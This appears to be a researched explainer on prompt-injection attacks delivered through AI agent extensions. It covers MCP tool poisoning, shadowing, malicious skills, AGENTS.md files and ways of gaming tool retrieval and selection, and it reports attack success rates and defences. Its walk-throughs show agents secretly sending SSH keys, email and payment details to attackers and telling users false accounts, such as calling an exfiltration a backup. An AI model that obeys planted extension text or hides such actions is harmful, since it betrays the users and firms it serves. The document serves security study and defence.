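# Instruction-based attacks through AI agent extensions

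## How an extension's text reaches the agent

An instruction-based attack on an AI agent works through text that the agent reads rather than code that a computer runs. Extensions, which are third-party add-ons to an agent (tool servers, skills, plugins or instruction files), can carry such text. People install them so that an agent can, for example, search the company's support tickets or fill in a PDF form, and a large part of what they install is prose telling the agent what to do and when. An attacker who writes or alters that prose may be able to change what the agent does without shipping conventional malware. The extent of the change depends first on when the text enters the model's context and what else is in that context.

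### The agent and its context window

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, reading the results and deciding what to do next. The model only produces text, so a program around it, called the harness, runs the tools. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes this cycle in the company's coding agent, Codex. The harness first puts the user's request into a prompt with other instructions and queries the model. If the model responds with a tool call, such as a command to read a file, the harness runs it, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model answers the user instead of calling a tool.

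The context window is all the text the model receives before choosing its next step. According to InfoQ (2026), which summarised OpenAI's account, Codex's first prompt has three parts: a system message with general rules, a list of tools, and an input that holds the user's message along with files such as AGENTS.md and details of the local machine. This text then grows because, as engineers at Anthropic point out, an agent running in a loop keeps generating material that might be relevant to its next step. The window soon holds message history and outside data as well as the original instructions.

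The text in an agent's context window comes from different people. The vendor wrote the system message and the user wrote the request, but a stranger may have written the tool descriptions, and another stranger the email the agent has just opened. The model receives all of this as one sequence and chooses its next step based on the whole. Vendors mark the separate parts and train their models to give some more weight. But this weighting is a learned tendency, and a sentence anywhere in the window can in principle influence any choice the model makes while the sentence is there.

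### When each kind of text loads

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard through which a server offers tools to an agent. Under its specification, the client, which runs on the agent's side, requests a list of tools from the server. The server returns a definition of each tool, containing a name, a plain-language description, a schema for the parameters, and optional annotations about how the tool behaves. The client can then place these definitions in the context window. The tool's author uses the description to tell the model what the tool does and when to use it. MCP's designers meant tools to be "model-controlled", so that the model finds and calls them based on its own understanding of the situation. They recommend, but do not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call.

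Clients have usually fetched the list of tools when connecting to the server, but the Model Context Protocol (2026) release of 28 July removed the opening handshake and the session. A client now asks for the list when it needs it and may keep a cached copy for a period that the server specifies. Some harnesses have also stopped showing the model every definition at the start. Anthropic's agent development kit uses tool search by default. The model sees a summary of the available tools, searches the catalogue when it needs something, and receives up to five full definitions, which stay in the context window until the kit condenses that part of the conversation. Tool search is meant to save space and improve accuracy. Fifty tools can take up 10,000 to 20,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and Anthropic reports that models choose less accurately with more than 30 to 50 tools in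 the window. Codex also defers loading tool definitions, according to AI Engineer (2026), which summarises a talk on the Codex harness.

With deferral, a hostile tool description may never load in full if nobody needs the tool. This protection is partial because the search matches queries against tool names and descriptions, both written by the attacker. An agent with fewer than about ten tools may also still load everything up front, which Anthropic notes is typically faster.

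A skill is a folder of instructions, and sometimes scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) reports that several dozen agent products have since adopted it, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Codex. The only required file is SKILL.md, which opens with a name and a short description, followed by the full instructions.

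Skill text loads in stages, which Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) calls progressive disclosure. When the agent starts, the harness copies the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt. If a skill seems relevant to the current task, the model calls a tool to read the whole of SKILL.md, which adds the full instructions to the context window. Those instructions may refer to other files, which the model opens only as needed. The model can also run a script without reading it, in which case only the script's output enters the context window.

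Li and colleagues represent the middle stage as a function r(q, mᵢ), where q is the user's request and mᵢ is the name and description of skill i. The function equals 1 if the model finds the skill relevant to the request and 0 if it does not. The model judges relevance by reading the text rather than applying a fixed rule. The skill's author writes mᵢ, and therefore supplies part of the text the model uses to decide whether to read the skill's full instructions. No mechanism checks that those instructions match the description.

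Persistent instruction files skip this decision. The common format is AGENTS.md, a Markdown file that tells a coding agent how to work in a given project. According to the format's own site, more than 60,000 open-source projects use it. *Writing an effective AGENTS.md* (Kearns, 2026) explains that the official guidance sets no mandatory sections and no schema. Codex reads these files once per run, before doing any work. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, it starts with a global file from the user's settings folder, then takes at most one file from each folder on the path from the top of the project down to the current folder. Codex joins the files in that order, up to 32 KiB by default, and later files override earlier ones because they come later in the prompt.

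A user who copies someone else's project also gets its instruction file, without choosing to install anything. According to *Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026), such a file can influence, among other things, what the agent ignores, which tools it uses and which files it trusts, even if the file contains no exploit code.

People often combine these extensions. OpenAI's *Customization* recommends pairing skills with MCP, with the skill defining the workflow and naming the tools to use, and it treats plugins as the installable package for distributing skills. A skill that can write to the file system can also edit AGENTS.md. Li and colleagues note that such an edit changes the agent's behaviour in sessions where the skill never loads.

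### Instructions among instructions

Prompt injection is text from a third party that makes a model follow the third party's instructions. In the familiar case, the text is in an email or a web page. For example, a user asks an agent to summarize an email, the email contains a line telling the agent to forward the inbox, and the model may comply. The agent opened the email as data to read and report on, so an instruction addressed to the agent is out of place, and a defender can look for it.

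The security company Invariant Labs applied the idea to tool descriptions in its *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025), which introduced the term "tool poisoning" for attacker instructions placed there. The researchers demonstrated the attack with a tool for adding numbers, whose description led a coding agent to hand over private files. They stressed that the model sees the full description, while users typically see a simplified one.

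Skills came under the same scrutiny in the month of their release. In *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections*, Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko (2025) took a PowerPoint skill published by Anthropic and added a line telling the agent to run a backup script after editing. The script sent the presentation to an outside server. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, ran the script and told the user that it had made a backup. No warning appeared because the experimenters had earlier told Claude Code not to ask again about commands of that kind. They report that the attack worked whether the line was in the skill's description or its body, and that the upload did not need a separate script. The paper shows that the attack is possible but gives no success rates.

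More generally, they argue that a filter that looks for instructions in data doesn't work on skills, because agents typically interpret every line of a skill as an instruction. Such a filter could flag an instruction hidden in an email, but it can't tell a bad line in a skill from the legitimate instructions around it. *SKILL-INJECT*, a later benchmark by Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026), therefore restates the defender's task as finding out whether any of the instructions a skill file is bound to contain are bad.

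Li and colleagues compare skills with databases. A program can protect a database from injected commands by sending the query template and the user's values through separate channels, so the database never treats a value as part of the query. Skills have no second channel. The model reads SKILL.md by calling a tool, much as it reads an email. A model that treated everything a tool returned as data would be safe from instructions in the email, but it could not follow the skill's instructions either.

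Ranking instructions by their source would not stop every attack. Li and colleagues hold that the specification gives an active skill the standing of the operator, the party that deploys the agent, though they add that models differ in what they do when a skill and a user disagree. Even if a vendor trained its model to rank the skill firmly below the user, this would help only where the two openly contradict each other. It would not block a skill's instruction to back up each file to a certain server if the user had said nothing to the contrary.

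Tool descriptions fall somewhere between emails and skills in how normal it is for them to contain instructions for the agent. A description can be expected to say when to use its tool, but a sentence on how to fill in the fields of another company's tool looks odd there, and a reviewer could object to it on that ground alone. The same sentence may be routine in a skill, because skills often direct other tools.

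### What the attacker controls

In an instruction-based attack, the attacker controls the text of an extension but not the model, its training, or the user's request. The attacker can access the user's machine only through what the agent does.

The simplest way for an attacker to get text to an agent is to publish a useful-looking extension, and Li and colleagues observe that no skill marketplace ties publication to a verified identity. An attacker can also take over an honest maintainer's account and reach the people who have already installed that maintainer's work. Or a malicious author can publish harmless text, wait for users and then change it. Invariant Labs used the term "rug pull" for the case where a server changes a tool's description after the client has approved the tool. The MCP specification allows a server's tools to change over time because honest servers get updates, so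 a client that does not compare the new description with the approved one will not detect a malicious change.

Li and colleagues describe a "consent gap" in skills. The user approves a skill's description and, at most, its text at the time, but the approval in effect covers every action the agent can take in all later sessions, even after the skill's content changes. Some products narrow the gap with permission prompts or by isolating the agent from the network and the file system, but the skill specification does not require them to.

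The attacker depends on users choosing to install the extension and must write its text without seeing their requests. Text written months earlier has to work when an unknown user asks for roughly what the attacker expected, in a context window full of other people's instructions.

Published threat models are often wider than this. Li and colleagues let the adversary ship scripts and control the packages those scripts download. SafeDep's *Agent Skills Threat Model* lists malicious scripts in the same table as instructions hidden in a skill's description or body. A real attack may well use both. The difference matters for defence because examining the code may reveal a malicious script, but a skill can do harm without containing any code.

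### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a small firm uses an agent to pay its bills. The agent's mail and payment tools come from MCP servers that the firm has good reason to trust, and someone in accounts installed its invoice skill from a public registry. The firm also wrote an instruction file that requires a person to approve any payment to a new bank account. A clerk asks the agent to pay last week's invoices.

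1. At the start the context window holds the system prompt, the firm's instruction file, the definitions of the two tools, the skill's name and description, and the clerk's request.
2. The model compares the request with the skill's description, finds that they match and reads SKILL.md. The stranger's full instructions are now in the window: where to look for invoices, which details to extract, how to check them and how to record a payment.
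3. The agent searches the mailbox. The invoices enter the window as data, along with whatever else the suppliers wrote.
4. The agent calls the payment tool with a payee, an account number and an amount for each invoice.
5. It sends the confirmations by mail and reports to the clerk.

Suppose the skill's author adds a sentence asking the agent to send a copy of every payment confirmation to the records address. This is bookkeeping if the address belongs to the firm, but if it belongs to the author, the firm is disclosing its payments to a stranger. Schmotz and colleagues, in the SKILL-INJECT benchmark, call this kind of inserted instruction contextual because it is legitimate in some settings and harmful in others, and the agent cannot tell from the wording alone which setting it is in.

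The skill's description is in the window from step 1 and its text from step 2, so the skill can influence several decisions that the clerk never sees. It can affect whether the agent uses the skill at all, and whether it pays through the firm's payment tool or another service recommended in the skill. Even when the agent chooses the right tool, the skill can affect how it fills in the call, such as which account number it gives the payment tool or who receives a copy of an email. The skill can also affect how the agent interprets the invoices. When a supplier's email announces new bank details, the agent may treat this as a routine update or as a common sign of fraud, and the skill may contain a line on how to treat such notices. Before paying, the agent must also judge whether the payment is safe to make without asking anyone. The firm's file requires approval for a new account, but the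 skill may contain a sentence stating that approval has already been given.

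## Influencing which tool the agent picks

The clerk's agent paid the invoices with a skill that someone in accounts had found in a public registry. The registry may well have held a dozen invoice skills, which its search ranked. When the clerk made the request, the agent had to choose which of its installed extensions to use. An attacker who wants to reach the firm's payments needs their skill to be chosen both times.

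During retrieval, a registry or a harness with tool search ranks many extensions against a request and keeps a shortlist. During selection, the model chooses from the shortlist. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes these steps as two functions. Given a request q and a library D of tool documents, the retriever returns Dₖ, the k documents most similar to q. The model E then takes q and Dₖ and outputs one tool, d*, written E(q, Dₖ) = d*. In a registry, a person may make the final choice instead, and might choose differently from a model reading the same list.

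### How a search ranks extensions

Searches of this kind commonly use embeddings. An embedding model converts a text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers or more, and its developers train it so that texts with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

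cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, if each vector had only two numbers, a request at (3, 4) and a description at (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. A search for "pay supplier bills" can therefore find a skill whose description mentions only invoices. The similarity does not depend on whether the description is true.

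Registries can add other signals. Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026), in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, model the ranking on ClawHub, the skill registry for the personal assistant OpenClaw, with this score for a skill s and a query q:

S(s, q) = lexical score + vector score + 0.08 log(1 + downloads)

The lexical score is based on the words the query and the skill share, and the vector score on the similarity of their embeddings. The skill's author writes the skill text used for both scores, and only the download count comes from other people.

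Suppose an honest invoice skill has 2,023 downloads and an attacker's copy has 579, the average that Saha and colleagues estimated from 3,000 ClawHub skills. They do not state the base of the logarithm. With natural logarithms, the download terms are 0.08 × ln 2,024 ≈ 0.61 and 0.08 × ln 580 ≈ 0.51, so the honest skill leads by 0.10. Editing the copy to raise its vector score by 0.10 would close that gap. In general, a gain of Δ in vector score offsets a factor of e^(Δ/0.08) in downloads (strictly, in downloads plus one), which is about 1.9 for a gain of 0.05, 3.5 for 0.10 and 12 for 0.20. With base-10 logarithms, downloads count for less, and a gain of 0.10 would offset a factor of nearly 18.

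A skill's earliest downloads raise its score the most under this formula. The first five add 0.14 (again using natural logarithms), more than the honest skill gains from having 1,444 more downloads than the copy.

### What added text did to the ranking

Saha and colleagues took 100 skills from ClawHub, the top 20 listed in each of five categories (email, travel, tax, health and prompts). They appended a 20-token "trigger", about 1% of the average file's length, to each SKILL.md file and changed nothing else in the package. An automated search built the trigger piece by piece, keeping whatever most raised the file's similarity to a target query such as "email". The search needed only the similarity scores and no knowledge of the embedding model's internals.

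With an OpenAI embedding model as the retriever, the edited skill outscored its original in 86% of cases. It reached the top ten in 80% of cases, but it competed with only 20 other skills, so random placement would put it there about 48% of the time. The top-three rate is more informative, at 56% compared with 14% by chance.

These results also depended on tuning the text to the right retriever. When the researchers ran the same search against two open embedding models and then tried the triggers on the OpenAI one, the edited skills still beat their originals about 80% of the time. But their scores rose by only 1.3% on average, and they reached the top ten in about 50% of cases, which is roughly chance. Triggers built from the open models' internal gradients did somewhat better, at about 60%. An edited skill can therefore be likely to beat its original and still barely move in the ranking.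 An attacker who does not know which embedding model a registry uses should expect to reach the top ten much less than 80% of the time.

The text also looks odd, because the examples in the paper end in strings of loosely related words that nobody would take for documentation. However, a user may not read to the end of a long file.

When Saha and colleagues calculated the full score, which includes downloads, and assigned the attacker 579 downloads, the edited skills outscored the baseline in 74% of cases. They then tried a skill with no downloads, using the 50 newest skills on ClawHub and tracking those skills' downloads for an hour. The edited variants won in 94% of cases at launch and in 40% an hour later. These results come from a ClawHub-style formula, not from placements on the live site.

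The formula may explain why the advantage faded so quickly. The trigger raised similarity by 16.4% on average, which is about 0.07 for a skill that started at 0.40. A rival gains twice that from five downloads. An unused skill would need a gain of 0.51 to match one with 579 downloads, or 0.22 if the formula uses base-10 logarithms. A 16.4% rise is too small for either, even from a starting similarity close to 1. Text alone can move a skill above others ranked close to it, but it does little for a new skill competing with widely downloaded ones.

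### How the model chooses from the shortlist

For the selection step, Saha and colleagues gave an agent two skills that did the same thing, an original and a copy with one sentence added to its description. The sentence was of one of four kinds:

- a claim of capability, for example that the skill is the best or most efficient for its purpose
- directive wording, which tells the agent to choose this skill
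- a claim of recency, such as active maintenance
- a claim of trustworthiness, for example that security staff vouch for it

GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-235B each made 2,000 choices, covering 100 skills, four kinds of sentence and five user requests per skill. On average, they chose the edited copy in 77.6% of trials, compared with the 50% expected if the edits had no effect. All four kinds of sentence made the models more likely to choose the edited copy, and capability claims and directives had the largest effect.

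The design leaves some doubt about what caused this. The paper says that the two skills differed only in the added sentence, but its printed examples also give the copy a name ending in "-pro", which itself promotes the copy. It reports no comparison with a neutral sentence of the same length. The one complete trial it prints also lists the copy first. If the other trials were set up the same way, name, length and position could each account for part of the 77.6%.

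Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, controlled for length and position by building pairs of tool listings from the same blocks of text, evening out their length with neutral filler and running every pair in both orders. He fixed his hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. The added text was four kinds of pure praise: superlatives, popularity, expert endorsement and promises of happy users. Together, they raised a tool's share by 44 percentage points for GPT-5.4-nano and 43 for GPT-5.4-mini. Superlatives had the largest effect of any single kind, which agrees with the result for capability claims in the skill experiment. Only the combination of all four remained statistically significant on new domains after correction for multiple tests. Wang calls the results provisional until independent raters have checked the phrases.

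Position mattered even more than praise. When the two listings were identical, both models picked the first one about 72 points more often than the second. In an earlier exploratory study, however, Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second slot. Making a claim checkable did not increase its effect on either model, and a precise specification did about as well as one superlative.

*ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a wider choice, with five real programming interfaces for each of ten tasks, such as weather forecasting and email validation. The attacker is a seller on a tool marketplace who can see how often agents call each tool. The seller uses a language model to rewrite their tool's name and description over ten rounds, revising them based on the resulting share of calls. When the tools were listed in shuffled order, an unedited tool got about 20% of calls. The best rewritten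 version averaged 81.6% on DeepSeek Chat, the figure the paper's abstract reports as its maximum. Averages on the other five models ranged from 34% (Llama 3.1) to 74% (GPT-OSS).

The paper's comparison condition is arguably more important than its attack. The researchers also appended one fixed, unoptimised passage to every target tool. It combined the same four ingredients: a claim of effectiveness, an instruction to call the tool, a claim of maintenance and claims of trust. This passage reached 89.5% on Grok 3 Mini and beat the optimised text on five of the six models, even though each ToolTweak score is the best of ten rounds, which somewhat favours the optimised text. An attacker can therefore get most of the effect by writing ordinary promotional text, without optimising it.

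A tool's name can also affect how often a model picks it. In a side test, Sneh and colleagues gave a model two tools that were identical except that one name ended in "1" and the other in "2", and the model selected them at very different rates. They suspect that the model reads the number as a ranking.

### Attacks prepared without seeing the target

A seller on a marketplace may get usage statistics, but an attacker who publishes a tool and waits for strangers to install it usually gets no feedback. Shi and colleagues designed their attack, ToolHijacker, for that situation. The attacker cannot query the target's retriever or model, or see its library of tools or its users' requests. They know only the kind of task they want their tool to be picked for. They therefore build a stand-in for the whole system from other models and invented requests, and tune the tool's description against it.

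The malicious tool's description has two parts, one written to get the tool onto the shortlist and the other to get the agent to pick it. The tests covered seven tasks in each of two tool collections, with 100 phrasings of each task and a shortlist of five. In the larger collection, which held 9,650 genuine tools, the malicious document reached the shortlist at least 95% of the time. GPT-4o chose the malicious tool in 96% of trials with the smaller collection and 85% with the larger one. The lowest rate among eight models was 70%, for Claude 3 Haiku.

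Testing each part of the tool's description alone shows how separate retrieval and selection are. With only the retrieval text, the tool always reached the shortlist, but the model chose it in just 5% of trials. With only the selection text, the tool reached the shortlist in 65% of trials and the model chose it in 63%, or nearly every time it appeared. With the complete description, the figures were 100% and 99%. These results come from a single task with GPT-4o. Older styles of prompt injection, such as a bare order to output the tool's name, mostly failed because they seldom resembled the request closely enough to reach the shortlist. Retrieval thus gives some protection, but only against attacks whose text doesn't closely resemble the request.

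Shi and colleagues also tried two models whose developers had trained them to ignore instructions placed in data. The attack still succeeded in at least 87% of trials on both. The researchers attribute this to their tool descriptions containing no obvious instructions. That may not be the whole explanation, since a later replication of ToolHijacker produced descriptions with blunt orders to always choose the tool. A simpler reason is that the models' task in these trials was to compare tool descriptions, which they could not do while disregarding what the descriptions said.

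That replication comes from *Spoofing the Toolbox* (Dai, Sun and Tao, 2026), which compares ToolHijacker and three other published attacks with the paper's own. In the paper's attack, a language model repeatedly revises a genuine tool's description to produce one that the agent will choose and that still reads like ordinary documentation. The agent saw ten tools at a time: the genuine one, the imitation and others for unrelated purposes. On tools from real MCP servers, the agent chose the imitation in 88.65% of trials. When the agent saw 20 tools, the rate was 80.14%.

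The effect also appears on models newer than those in the original ToolHijacker tests. GPT-5 picked tools 92% of the time when their descriptions had been tuned on Llama 3.3, and Qwen3.8, a model from August 2026, picked them 75% of the time. In the same test, ToolHijacker succeeded 81% of the time on GPT-5 but only 43% of the time on one of the Qwen coding models.

The optimised wording is rather mild. In the printed example, the winning description differs from the genuine one only in calling the tool reliable and mentioning precision. Dai and colleagues asked 20 people to rank sets of six descriptions from most suspicious (1) to least suspicious (6). The average rank was 4.03 for the genuine descriptions, 4.00 for the new attack and 2.68 for ToolHijacker. Twenty raters are too few to prove that people can never tell the difference, but a user who reads the description before approving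 the call is unlikely to object to the word "reliable".

### When the tools differ

Most of these experiments ask the model to choose between equally good tools. A real registry is more varied, so wording should matter less there. The evidence partly supports this.

Dai and colleagues varied the number of genuine tools that could serve the request. The agent picked the imitation 88.65% of the time when there was one genuine tool and 75.88% of the time when there were three. Random choice among the suitable tools would have produced rates of 50% and 25%, so the imitation's lead over chance grew from 39 points to 51. More competitors reduce the attacker's share, but they do not make the model less susceptible to the wording.

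Real differences in capability can matter more than praise. In some of Wang's pairs, the praised tool could not do the job. When it covered the wrong region or language, neither GPT model ever picked it, with or without praise, and the order of the listings stopped mattering. But when the tool had a numeric limit too small for the task, praise raised GPT-5.4-nano's wrong choices from 16% to 51% and GPT-5.4-mini's from 0% to 21%. The worst case was a request involving a 300 MB file, where one of the tools accepted at most 5 MB. The nano model chose that tool half the time without praise and 80% of the time with it.

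Praise mainly affects the choice between equivalent tools, though it also misleads small models when they compare quantities. The selection rates of 77.6% and 88.65% come from choices between equivalent tools, so they overstate how often agents would pick a tool with a praise-filled listing in a market where tools differ.

It is a better guide to what a deliberate attacker can achieve, for two reasons. An attacker can create the tie by copying a popular skill, which is more or less what the edited copies in these experiments were. And the unsuitable tools in Wang's pairs stated their limits honestly, whereas a malicious author can claim the right coverage, and the model usually chooses from the description alone.

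Models also differ in how much a sales pitch affects their choice of tool. In an exploratory test with five tools, three models picked the one with the pitch in every trial, regardless of its position in the list. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked it in 47% of trials, still more than twice the 20% expected by chance.

### Advertising and manipulation

Sneh and colleagues compare the effect to search engine optimisation, and their attacker is a legitimate business. Where providers charge per call, every honest provider has a reason to do the same. If the promoted tool is as good as its rivals, the user loses little and the harm falls on competitors. The spoofed tool that Dai and colleagues describe gets chosen by the same means, possibly with identical text, but then does something harmful while returning a normal-looking result. A chosen extension may also change the arguments in calls to other tools.

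It is hard to separate legitimate tool descriptions from manipulative ones by whether they are true. "Actively maintained" is useful information if the author updates the tool every week and deceptive if not, but checking this requires the update history. Superlatives are worse, since nobody can check whether a weather tool is world-class.

Directive wording looks like a better candidate for a ban, but banning it would not achieve much. A registry could reasonably forbid a sentence that orders the agent to prefer one tool over all others, since it gives the agent no information about the tool. But a description is supposed to say when the agent should use the tool, so there would be no clear line between forbidden and permitted sentences. Wang's praise also contained no orders and still moved about 43 points of share, and the printed example from Dai and colleagues has none either. A filter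 strict enough to stop that kind of text would also reject many honest listings.

For a defender it therefore seems more practical to reduce the influence of persuasive wording in general than to decide which authors meant harm.

### Paraphrasing and perplexity filtering

Sneh and colleagues tested paraphrasing, in which the agent's own model rewrites every tool description in neutral language before choosing. This worked well against the fixed sales passage, reducing the target tool's share from 89% to 23% on Grok 3 Mini and from 69% to 30% on DeepSeek, close to the 20% that an even split would give. It worked less well against optimised text, where the share fell from 82% to 49% on DeepSeek and only from 74% to 63% on GPT-OSS.

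The researchers then let the attacker optimise against an agent that was already paraphrasing. The share rose again, to 60% on DeepSeek and 68% on GPT-OSS. On Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 it was as high as with no defence.

Paraphrasing left the tools' names unchanged, and names influence which tool the agent picks. It also removes tone but keeps content, so a false claim about what a tool can do survives a faithful paraphrase. ToolTweak's attacking model was prompted to bias the factual claims as well as the wording. These trials showed the agent all five tools, so they didn't test whether paraphrasing would help at the retrieval step.

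A registry can go further and keep promotional text away from the agent. When Wang presented capabilities and limits as structured fields without promotional text, GPT-5.4-nano's correct choices on numeric limits rose from 49% to 88%. With the promotional text left next to the fields, the figure was 75%. A tool's author can still enter a false number, but a registry can test whether a mail tool accepts 500 recipients, while it has no way to test a claim like "world-class". In Wang's exploratory study, a "Sponsored" label cut the promoted tool's share by 26 to 34 percentage points on four of five models, but someone has to know which listings to label. A warning in the system prompt had a clear effect on only one of the five.

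Perplexity filtering looks for text that reads unnaturally. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens it is

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁))

where p is the probability that the model gave each token after seeing the ones before it. Fluent prose scores low and jumbled words score high, so a filter can reject whatever lies above a threshold.

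Persuasive descriptions are hard to detect by perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, because they are fluent. Sneh and colleagues scored descriptions with GPT-2 and found that the attacking model's text had lower perplexity on average than the genuine descriptions, but the two distributions overlapped almost completely. Rejecting descriptions with low perplexity would also penalise authors who write well. The attackers' descriptions did tend to be much longer, and the researchers think that length and perplexity together might support a simple classifier, though they did not build one.

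Shi and colleagues set the threshold of their perplexity filter to flag about 1% of genuine tools. The filter missed all seven of the fluent ToolHijacker descriptions in each of the two collections. Scoring short windows of text instead of whole descriptions caught one of the seven in the smaller collection and none in the larger. The windowed score did a little better against a version of the attack that optimises individual tokens and reads less naturally, catching three of seven in one collection and two of seven in the other. With so few documents, the percentages mean little, but the direction agrees with the GPT-2 result. Dai and colleagues made low perplexity one of the goals of their optimisation, so their attack leaves even less signal for a perplexity filter to detect.

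Perplexity filtering might be more useful at the retrieval step. The triggers that raised skills in the simulated ClawHub ranking include runs of unrelated words, which should stand out when perplexity is scored window by window, even if they make up only 1% of a long file. Saha and colleagues don't report testing their triggers this way. An attacker could try to evade the filter by writing the retrieval text as normal prose, as the fluent version of ToolHijacker already does.

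## How one tool's description changes the use of other tools

A tool that the agent never calls can still affect what the agent does, because its description shares the context window with the other tools' descriptions. An attacker can use this to change how the agent handles a tool that the user has good reason to trust.

### Why the agent need not call the tool

Suppose an agent has n tools with descriptions d₁ to dₙ. Leaving aside the system prompt and the history, the model M turns a request q into a call:

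M(q, d₁, …, dₙ) = (t, args)

Here t is the tool the model chooses and args are the values it fills in. Every tool's description is an input, whichever tool the model chooses, so adding a calculator changes the input to a later decision about email. This normally makes no difference, because a calculator's description has nothing to do with email, but it can if the calculator's developer includes a sentence about email in that description.

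A conventional plugin can't do anything until it runs, so a permission system can check it then. Clients that ask the user to confirm each tool call also check at that point. But a tool's description can take effect as soon as it is in the context window, before there is any call to confirm. Even if the servers behind two tools run on different machines and exchange no data, the tools' descriptions end up in the same prompt. If the harness uses tool search, the prompt includes only the descriptions it has loaded.

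### The calculator demonstration

Invariant Labs ran two experiments for its April 2025 post, both with the coding agent Cursor. The first went as follows:

1. The researchers connected Cursor to a server with a tool for adding two numbers. The tool also had a text parameter called "sidenote".
2. The full description entered the context window. Below a line about addition, it directed the agent to copy two private files into the sidenote: Cursor's own MCP configuration and an SSH key, which lets its holder log in to other computers. It claimed that the tool would not work otherwise.
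3. When asked for a sum, the agent read both files using the file access it already had for coding.
4. It then called the calculator with the two numbers and the contents of the files, which sent them to the malicious server.

Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog hid the key even in the expanded view. The configuration file typically holds credentials for the user's other MCP servers, so stealing it could expose those servers too.

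The agent called the malicious tool in this experiment but did not need to in the second. The researchers connected Cursor to a trusted server with an email tool and to a malicious one with a calculator. The calculator's description claimed that, for technical reasons, all email had to go to a certain address. Cursor then sent the user's messages to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. The agent never mentioned the change, and the address appeared only in the call's arguments. A log of the tools used would list only the trusted email tool. Invariant Labs calls this attack "shadowing".

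The post demonstrates both attacks on a single client and gives no success rates.

### Added steps, changed arguments and overridden rules

Suppose the firm from the invoice example also installs a currency converter, which its agent never calls because all its suppliers bill in the same currency. The converter's description could still interfere with payments in several ways.

An attacker could use one tool's description to add a step before a legitimate call, for example by claiming that the agent must export the supplier list before making any payment. The agent would call a tool it has permission to use and then pay the invoice as asked, so the clerk would see nothing wrong. The added step does not always complete the theft. If the agent reads a private file, the contents enter its context window, but the attacker still needs a way to get them out. In Invariant's first experiment, the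 sidenote served this purpose.

Microsoft (2026) described an attack of this kind in a warning published on 30 June. In its scenario, a finance team's agent uses a third-party server to check suppliers' bank details. Someone changes the description of the server's tool after the team has approved it. The new description contains an instruction for the agent to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach a summary to its next call, supposedly to help detect fraud. When an analyst then asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent sends the summary with the query, and the server returns a normal-looking answer. Each action is within the agent's permissions. The scenario is a walk-through with no measured success rate. Microsoft writes that such techniques were observed in 2026 against a growing range of enterprise agents, but names no affected organisation.

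The converter's description could also change an argument in a legitimate call. It might claim that all payments go through a clearing account and give the attacker's account number, which the agent would then enter as the payee. The agent would call the expected tool at the expected time, with one wrong value. The payment itself would send the money to the attacker, who would not need a separate way to extract it.

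Finally, the converter's description could override a rule that came with a trusted tool. Suppose the payment tool's description includes an instruction to take account numbers from the firm's approved supplier list, never from an invoice. An attacker could write in the converter's description that the list is out of date and the invoice takes precedence. The agent would then have two conflicting instructions about the payment tool, one of them from someone with no connection to that tool. If the agent followed the converter's instruction, anyone who could get a false invoice into the mailbox could be paid. Invariant Labs lists overriding other servers' rules among the dangers of shadowing. Its email experiment comes close to showing this, since the calculator's description redefined what the trusted tool's recipient field was for.

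### How often models complied in 2025

In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured added steps and changed arguments across 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. They used language models to write the poisoned descriptions and checked them by hand. The paper reports 1,348 test cases, but its figures for each attack type add up to 1,497. In each case, the model received an ordinary user request and one poisoned description among a real server's tools.

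The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the model called a legitimate tool to carry out the malicious action. They counted a call to the poisoned tool itself as a failure, and such calls made up 18.9% of the failures they analysed. The success rates therefore understate how often the tool's description changed the model's behaviour. They may still overstate the harm, because the researchers scored the models' calls without checking for actual damage.

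The table gives results from August 2025 for 10 of the 20 model settings. The first column of figures covers all attack types and wordings. The other two cover only attacks that used the basic wording and were triggered by a request unrelated to the poisoned tool.

| Model | All attacks | Added step | Changed argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 72.8% | 56.7% | 90.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.9% | 57.1% | 79.7% |
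| Phi-4 | 70.2% | 65.5% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.8% | 43.4% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.7% | 47.2% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 58.5% | 42.4% | 65.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.3% | 42.2% | 47.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 23.7% | 10.1% | 37.1% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 14.9% | 1.2% | 19.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning off | 5.1% | 1.2% | 8.2% |

The average success rate across all 20 settings was 36.5%. Attacks that changed arguments succeeded 46.7% of the time, and attacks that added steps succeeded 26.7% of the time. The success rate for added steps rose to 36.7% when the user asked for something the poisoned tool claimed to do. Wang and colleagues suggest that models are less likely to detect a changed argument because the call still matches what the user wanted.

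When an attack failed, it was usually because the model ignored the malicious text and did what the user had asked. A low rate in this table therefore does not mean that the model recognised the attack. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in less than 3% of cases.

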